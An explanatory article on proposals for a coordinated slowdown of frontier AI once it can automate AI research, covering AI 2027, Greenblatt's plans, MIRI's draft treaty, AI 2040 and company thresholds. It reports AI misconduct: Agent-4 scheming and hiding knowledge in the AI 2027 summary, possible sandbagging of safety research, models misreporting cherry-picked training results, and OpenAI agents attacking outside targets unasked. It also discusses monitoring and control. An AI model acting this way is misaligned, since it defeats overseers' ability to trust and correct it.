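# Proposals for a coordinated, multi-year slowdown of frontier AI once it can automate AI research

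## Why slow AI when it can automate AI research

AI companies now use their own AI systems to build the next ones. In response, several groups have proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Governments and companies would slow development at about the point where AI systems can do most AI research, keep it slow for years, and use the time to make later systems safe. The most detailed proposal is the scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to a 2026 report by the US think tank IFP.

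### How frontier AI improves

Progress at the frontier comes mainly from more compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run a system, and from better algorithms. "Algorithms" here includes training methods, model designs, the choice of data and anything else that gets a more capable system out of the same compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies the two and calls the product effective compute. A model trained with three times last year's compute and algorithms three times as efficient is about as capable as one trained with last year's algorithms and nine times the compute.

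Getting more compute mostly takes money, chips and electricity, while improving algorithms takes research, and AI systems do a growing share of that research. AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: writing code, designing and running experiments, and choosing what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this work roughly into engineering (implementing experiments, fixing bugs, building datasets) and science (forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results, deciding which ideas should get compute). So far, AI has been most useful for engineering, especially coding.

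### The loop, and what could damp it

If AI systems speed up AI research, each generation can help produce the next one sooner. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generations take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and however many follow, they all arrive within 24 months of the start. Such rapid progress is called an intelligence explosion. It is expected to lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

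Research also gets harder over time because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each generation takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the intervals shrink more slowly, from 12 months to 9, 6.75 and about 5, and the whole series takes 48 months. If each generation takes more than twice as much research as the last, difficulty grows faster than research speed, so the intervals lengthen and there is no explosion.

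Experiments are the most obvious brake. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it by training models, which ties up chips, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips mostly wait in a queue. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and experiment compute count equally, so that with compute fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour: nine times the labour gives three times the progress. Put that into the example. Each generation still doubles the labour, but research now goes only about 1.4 times as fast, which is less than the rise in difficulty, and the intervals creep up from 12 months to 12.7 and 13.5. The AI systems are just as good as before, and the explosion has gone. (None of these figures is an estimate; small changes in them flip the outcome, which is a large part of why experts disagree.)

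A shortage of compute for experiments might stop AI systems from building increasingly capable successors. A company can ease that shortage by buying more chips, or its researchers can get more out of each experiment. Researchers call the second ability research taste. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) singles it out as a multiplier on compute, because someone who picks the right experiments needs fewer of them. An AI system with good research taste would therefore ease the shortage too.

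### The argument for timing

The case for slowing down at this point has three steps.

1. Before AI systems can do most AI research, they help little with safety research, which calls for many of the same skills. A year gained at this stage is mainly a year of human work.
2. Well after this point, events may outrun human oversight. Toner and colleagues describe two ways this could happen: people understand less of the research as AI systems take it over, and they have less time to notice a problem and respond before the next system arrives.
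3. Time is therefore worth most near the point itself. The systems can by then do a great deal of work on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend), and people can still check that work.

If AI makes each safety researcher ten times as productive, a one-year delay near the point when AI can automate AI research allows ten times as much safety work as a one-year delay long before then.

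A sceptic can reject the second step by denying that the loop is strong. If experiments or hard-to-automate tasks keep progress slow enough for people to follow, automating AI research brings no sudden change. A sceptic can also accept that progress inside the laboratories will be fast but doubt that it will quickly reach the outside world. Some participants in the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* thought that systems good at AI research would still need costly data and slow trial and error before they could do much in fields such as manufacturing or biology. That lag would give governments time to react without a slowdown.

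The first step looks weaker than it did a year or two ago. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic had its Claude models and two human researchers work on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. This was a single problem with a clear score to improve, but the result suggests that the valuable period may begin before AI can do most AI research.

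The third step seems to me-free of direct evidence either way, and it carries the most weight.

The argument depends most on its third step, which has little direct evidence for or against it. That step requires AI systems whose safety research people can trust. Much capability research can be scored, whereas experts often disagree about what good safety research looks like. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed on the better one. It still estimated that other researchers would agree with its labels only 77% of the time. A misaligned system could also do safety research badly on purpose.

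### How far automation had come by late 2026

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

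A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the research itself, because growth in training compute did not speed up and better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If compute and algorithms contributed equally before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. By the square-root rule, that takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because the easy ideas also run out faster. She calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

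Other measurements are less clear. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is visible in Anthropic's unreleased models but not in public ones. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on *AI 2040*, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A faster trend also need not come from a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an acceleration on three of four measures to the arrival of reasoning models.

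Research taste could ease the compute bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it with eight open-ended AI research tasks that separate judgement from coding. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

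The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by at least half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the tasks may not reward invention. The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

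Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, directly tested whether AI models can invent new methods. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After Owen and Bye adjusted for running time, Sol reached 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5 made no real improvement. The test covered only one technique, and newer models have come out since. Both models also reran near-identical training runs until chance produced a better number, then wrote up the results misleadingly. This should worry supporters of a slowdown more than the scores, because safety research done this way would take people a lot of time to check.

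### What the experts disagree about

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparation should start now, but disagreed about how likely one is. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

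Toner and colleagues trace the split to four different pictures of how research works. In the first, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work and each gain speeds up the next. In the second, automation spreads just as far, but the returns are too small to sustain this feedback loop. The third is based on Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project goes only twice as fast. In the fourth, people keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of contributions that AI cannot yet make, so they stay central even if progress is rapid.

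They think new data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. When models fail at a task, one observer sees evidence of a bottleneck, while another sees a tooling problem that will soon disappear. Measurements from 2026 partly support this view. Anthropic's acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has already levelled off, but progress could still level off once AI has taken over the tasks that are easy to specify and score.

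The TasteVal results show how much depends on automating the last part of AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the kinds of taste they did not measure improve just as quickly. In a second model, from economics, they found that algorithmic progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

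### Slowdown, pause and shutdown

"Slowing AI" can refer to three policies. In a slowdown, AI capabilities keep rising, but at a controlled pace. In a pause, capabilities stay at a fixed level for a time while people keep using and studying existing systems. A shutdown ends frontier development.

A slowdown here means slower progress than automation would otherwise bring. If AI systems could make five years of progress in one, a rule that held progress to its old rate would be a fivefold slowdown. IFP favours a milder version, which would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing capabilities. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today.

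The choice among the three depends heavily on the third step of the argument. If AI systems near the automation point can do useful safety research, a slowdown would let people use them for it, while a pause below that level would keep them from being built. But if people could not check that research, they would have much less to gain from reaching that point and more reason to stop before it.

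## The main proposals and how long each would last

The main proposals would slow or stop frontier AI for from a few months to several decades. Most would let AI systems become able to do AI research, but one would stop development before then. The earliest is a forecast, which its writers warned readers not to treat as advice.

### A few months: the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, fifteen months before *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings. It describes month by month how a fictional US company, OpenBrain, might automate AI research while competing with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI system that outperforms any human at AI research. The company's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but DeepCent is only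 two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the US government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a later AI system kills almost everyone, while in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so that they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can monitor. Several dozen outside researchers join the safety team. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict each other. The team works out that Agent-4 had learned a great deal about how AI systems work internally and had hidden it, planning to make the next system loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4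 down and goes back to an older model, Agent-3.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without someone noticing. It is also weaker, speeding up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which is aligned, still reasons in plain English, and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3 follows in February, and Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April. Some safety researchers then beg for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

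By these dates, the slowdown delays OpenBrain by about three months, the time it needs to get back to October's level. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the delay at "a few months" in a footnote. Comparing the two endings gives a similar figure, since in the race ending a system far beyond the best human researchers is at work by November 2027, about five months before Safer-4. Research remains fast during the slowdown. At Safer-1's speed, three months bring as much algorithmic progress as people without AI would make in five years.

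The slowdown is coordinated only within the US. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five trailing US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. In December 2027 China wants a mutual slowdown, and diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency, but they agree on nothing. AI systems on both sides negotiate a US-China deal only in July 2028, three months after superintelligence. The two countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the treaty. The deal averts a war but doesn't slow AI.

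On the scenario's website, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "not a recommendation or exhortation". They endorse the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but not many of the decisions that follow. The slowdown ending also needs a lot of luck. OpenBrain has to catch Agent-4 scheming, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that a real company would miss this. OpenBrain then has to find a working alignment method in about three months. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

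### Greenblatt's scenarios: how much time political will could buy

Ryan Greenblatt approached the problem from the other end, by asking how much time different amounts of political will would buy. His unit is lead time, the period a careful developer can spend on safety before a less careful one catches up. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five situations in October 2025:

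- In Greenblatt's Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control.
- In his Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work.
- In his Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment. It then hands work over to AI systems quickly, and perhaps in a "janky" way.
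- In his Plan D, the company as a whole makes little effort. A small team inside it has some compute and tries to get as much safety research as it can out of the available AI systems.
- In his Plan E, hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the priority is to create the political will for something better.

Ten years is 13 to 60 times as long as the lead in his Plan C. The slowdown in *AI 2027* falls between his Plans B and C, because the government steps in, as in Plan B, but the time gained is only a few months, as in Plan C. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That would be at the bottom of the range for Plan C.

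Greenblatt thinks the risk of an AI takeover would be far lower with a ten-year slowdown than with one of a few months. Even so, he thought most effort should go into his Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, rather than into the ten-year version. Working on the plan with the best outcome can be a poor use of effort if that plan is unlikely to happen.

### An open-ended halt: the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

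In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a full draft treaty with no end date, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable while people keep using existing systems. The halt would come before AI can automate AI research, so AI development would stop before reaching the period that the other plans try to lengthen.

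Under this proposal, states would build up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments would then locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. The main limit would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly twenty times that limit. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission.

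A limit on compute alone would soon stop limiting capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit five years from now would match one trained with about 240 times as much compute today. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to lower the limit every year, reaching 10²² after a little over four years. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban, but a halt that might last decades could not work without it.

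The agreement would end when certain conditions are met, which might include years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the field's methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say meeting the conditions could take decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that it is easier for leaders to shorten a long halt than to extend a short one.

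Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems could shorten the slowdown by doing the safety research. Early systems probably wouldn't be good enough to finish it quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be either aligned already or controlled so tightly that people could get honest work out of them even if they were misaligned. Scher and colleagues think neither condition is likely to be met, and that it would be hard to tell if one had been.

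They also admit that the halt could fail. If a secret state project came close to superintelligence, leaders might prefer to abandon the agreement and race. Their draft mostly controls training, because they assumed when they wrote it that nobody yet had a system able to automate much of AI research. If such a system exists, people can use it to find more efficient algorithms, so governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that this point is near or has partly arrived. A halt agreed now would probably need more intrusive checks than the draft contains.

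### *AI 2040* year by year

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, mainly recommends policies, though it also predicts their effects. Its central change is that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he explains that its basic assumption is that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave realistically, including by cheating when that benefits them.

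The scenario starts with a rush to automate AI research. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation. By then, in the scenario, AI dominates the US presidential election, and in 2029 the new administration makes a deal with China. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect.

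AI development continues after the deal. From about 2030 the two countries restrict dangerous improvements in algorithms and set a ceiling on AI capabilities, which they raise together in steps. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them worldwide, and other countries join the deal in return for a share of the benefits. In the mid-2030s the two countries hold the ceiling for several years at about the level of the best human experts. The economy keeps growing extremely fast because millions or billions of copies of these systems can work at once.

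The AI systems spend much of the hold on alignment research. People do not have to trust them fully at the start, because the systems run in guarded data centres where other AI systems and human monitors watch them. Alexander thinks such control could work for systems as capable as top human experts but not for superintelligence, so the plan holds capabilities at that level. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, governments give aligned systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards.

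The deal lasts about eleven years before superintelligence, which arrives ten years later than in the scenario's baseline. The hold at expert level, when AI systems can do the most safety work, lasts only about five of those years. Alexander's post says the plan is to use the expert-level systems for about ten years, which does not match his own dates of the mid-2030s and 2040. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first listed author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

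The year 2040 isn't a deadline. Alexander says that superintelligence follows the handover so quickly only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if aligned AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, wanted a slower handover and suggested removing the dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argues that without dates the story would be too vague to examine. He would also prefer a slower handover, and says the scenario's writers would too.

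A longer delay before the handover has its own dangers, and Alexander gives four reasons for aiming at a decade or two:

1. The deal might collapse. The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but by his account the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.
2. Either country might be hiding chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing ones, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.
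3. Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might be doing it.
4. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during the delay, and advanced AI might help to prevent them. Alexander thinks this argument allows a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades and not centuries.

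The figure of about ten years depends most on the estimate about hidden chips. That estimate depends on how many chips stay hidden and how fast a small secret project could improve its algorithms, both of which are hard to know in advance. If a secret project needed only four years to build the AI that the slowdown is meant to delay, a ten-year slowdown would give the cheater a head start instead of giving everyone more time.

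### The alternatives to Plan A within *AI 2040*

The scenario also describes four other ways the United States could respond, which Mowshowitz summarises briefly. Their letters resemble Greenblatt's but stand for strategies rather than amounts of political will.

Plan B is for the US to fight China, sabotaging rival AI projects to gain time. Plan C is to "burn the lead", meaning the front-runner alone slows down until its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz compares Plan C to *AI 2027*, with somewhat more awareness of the risks. Plan D is to race to superintelligence, which he thinks is still mostly what is happening. Plan S is to shut down frontier AI development, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of these proposals for doing so.

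The AI Futures Project rejects Plan C as a strategy to rely on because it does not expect the leader to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. Still, according to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the scenario's supplement on alignment research sets out what a responsible company should do under Plan C. Preparing for Plan C makes sense because Plan A, the full plan, is unlikely. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

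The scenario expresses some sympathy for Plan S but does not recommend it. It expects a shutdown to be unstable over time and hard to win support for, whereas gradual progress gives countries a reason to stay in the deal. Nate Soares of MIRI, also quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people doing alignment research with AI systems would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, and he sees that switch as the most useful thing a slowdown could lead to.

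### Why the durations differ so much

| Proposal | What starts it | Who coordinates | How long | Capability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | A committee vote in October 2027, after signs that an automated AI researcher is misaligned | One US company and the US government | About three months to regain the earlier level; six months to superintelligence | No fixed ceiling; weaker, more readable models first |
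| Greenblatt's Plan A | Strong international cooperation | Many governments | About 10 years | Slow, controlled increase |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | The US government decides to secure lead time | The US government | 1–3 years | No stated ceiling |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company decides to spend its lead | One company | 2–9 months | No stated ceiling |
| Scher and colleagues | An international agreement, before AI can automate AI research | A coalition led by the US and China | Until conditions are met, potentially decades | Existing models, and new training up to 10²⁴ operations |
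| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | A US-China deal in 2029 | The US and China, then other countries | About 11 years | A rising ceiling, then a hold at top-expert level from the mid-2030s |

The short plans are short because developers outside them would keep working. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not restrain other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates roughly match Greenblatt's ranges for one company and for the US government. They also show why a ten-year plan would require the two countries to bring in the rest of the world or keep the necessary chips away from it.

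Once every serious developer has joined the agreement, the slowdown can last only as long as the agreement holds. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expects cheating and technical progress to weaken the agreement over time, so it aims to finish within about a decade. Scher and colleagues see the same danger but try to prevent it by banning research that would make secret projects easier. If some of that research continues despite the ban, their halt faces much the same time limit as *AI 2040*, but with less capable AI systems to help with the safety work.

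The proposals differ most in who does that work. Alexander imagines AI systems putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment during the hold. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If 10,000 of them worked on alignment for thirty years, they would supply 300,000 researcher-years, less than 0.01% of Alexander's figure. Someone who trusts the AI systems' work can therefore think five years at expert level is plenty. A sceptic will consider those billions of researcher-years mostly worthless, and will think *AI 2040* offers little more than eleven years of human research, carried out while increasingly capable AI systems are running.

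## What would start the slowdown: thresholds and conditional commitments

Any plan to slow AI once it can automate AI research needs a way to tell when it can. *AI 2040* mostly avoids this problem, because its slowdown begins when the United States and China sign a deal in 2029. People who want the start to depend on evidence have turned to conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a measured condition holds. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that it and other AI companies get ready to slow down together in case AI models start to build the next generation themselves (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

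Conditional commitments appeal to people who disagree about how much automated research will speed up AI. Someone who doubts it will do so by much expects the condition never to be met, and so gives up little by agreeing to the commitment. IFP therefore hopes that concrete thresholds would let these skeptics compromise with people who expect a large speedup.

### How a conditional commitment can fail

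A complete commitment specifies a condition, a way to measure it, an action to take when it is met, and someone with the power to enforce that action. Suppose a company promises to slow down "when AI does most of our research". If AI writes 95% of the code while people choose every experiment, the company could honestly claim either that the condition has been met or that it hasn't. A precise condition is no better if the only people who can measure it work for the company and would rather it weren't met. The commitment may also require too little, such as only writing a report once the threshold is reached.

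A company can change its promise if nobody outside the company can enforce it. Three successive versions of Anthropic's safety policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision helps a policy keep up with the technology, but outsiders can't count on a current condition still being in the policy when it would apply.

Some commitments to slow down apply only if rivals slow down too. This condition protects a careful company from falling behind, but it can also prevent any slowdown. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep their promises without slowing down. Someone has to start both slowdowns at the same time and then check that both companies comply.

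The condition also has to be met early enough to leave time for a response. METR needed 11 weeks to assess research at Anthropic. If moving staff and chips into other work took another three months, the response would come almost half a year after the evaluators began. If AI were progressing at double the usual pace, it would have made nearly a year's ordinary progress by then.

### The companies' own thresholds

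Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI research automation. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how its account of its closeness to the threshold changed in its filings for investors. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then on 10 November that it had met it. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, in the safety document for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

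Zinner notes that both judgements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

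The company's next obligations are less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. In October it said that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans to have a framework for this by mid-January. Anthropic therefore declared the condition met about nine weeks before it expected to have a policy on pace.

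OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets two thresholds for a model's ability to automate AI research. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model more strongly against theft. The upper threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research. One sign would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At that level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be below High.

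The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. At the lower level, AI's help leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates." At the upper level, AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. For both levels, the framework calls for stronger security and a review of the risks before Google uses such a model widely, even inside the company. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had reached neither level.

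Under these conditions, the three companies would act at different times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, OpenAI's order to halt needs something like a fivefold speed-up, and Google says "substantially" without giving a number. If each company agreed to slow down when the others reached their thresholds, Anthropic would be waiting for OpenAI through most of the acceleration. A rival could also free OpenAI from its promise, because OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

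### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

Many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that now has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. They include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They conclude that society may need "the option to buy time".

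The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't promise to slow down themselves, and they don't specify a threshold, speed or date. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

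IFP points out that the signatories give no specific justification for their claims, and that many different policies would satisfy their request. A week later, the AI Futures Project defined pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require this of American companies with little setup time. Better tools would make pacing less burdensome and more effective, but they don't think the government should wait for them.

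### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026) went further in September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time to slow down had come. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

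Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outside evaluators could check whether companies keep later promises, but they wouldn't slow development themselves. Amodei thought that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk.

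In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also add "speed limits" on AI improving itself and a wider system for pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

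Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Because each such model starts its own waiting period, regulators don't have to identify one moment when automation begins. The rule still needs a measure of "significantly greater". Without one, a company could finish a series of slightly better models, none of which triggers the wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one whose waiting period had ended.

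For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). It will extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, only just reaching the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even this is generous, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when the company could continue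 it with its previous model. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless rivals do too.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Compute is the easiest measure to use for a threshold. Before starting a training run, a company knows roughly how many operations it will take, and inspectors can count chips. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number to define a frontier model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which a count of operations does not measure. Epoch AI adds that some uses of compute contribute more to capability than others, and that tools such as web search improve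 a model after training.

The disclosure worries some supporters of *AI 2040*, whose plan relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to be dangerous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) asked whether unmonitored clusters may already be that large. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. Either way, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed several models that advanced the frontier.

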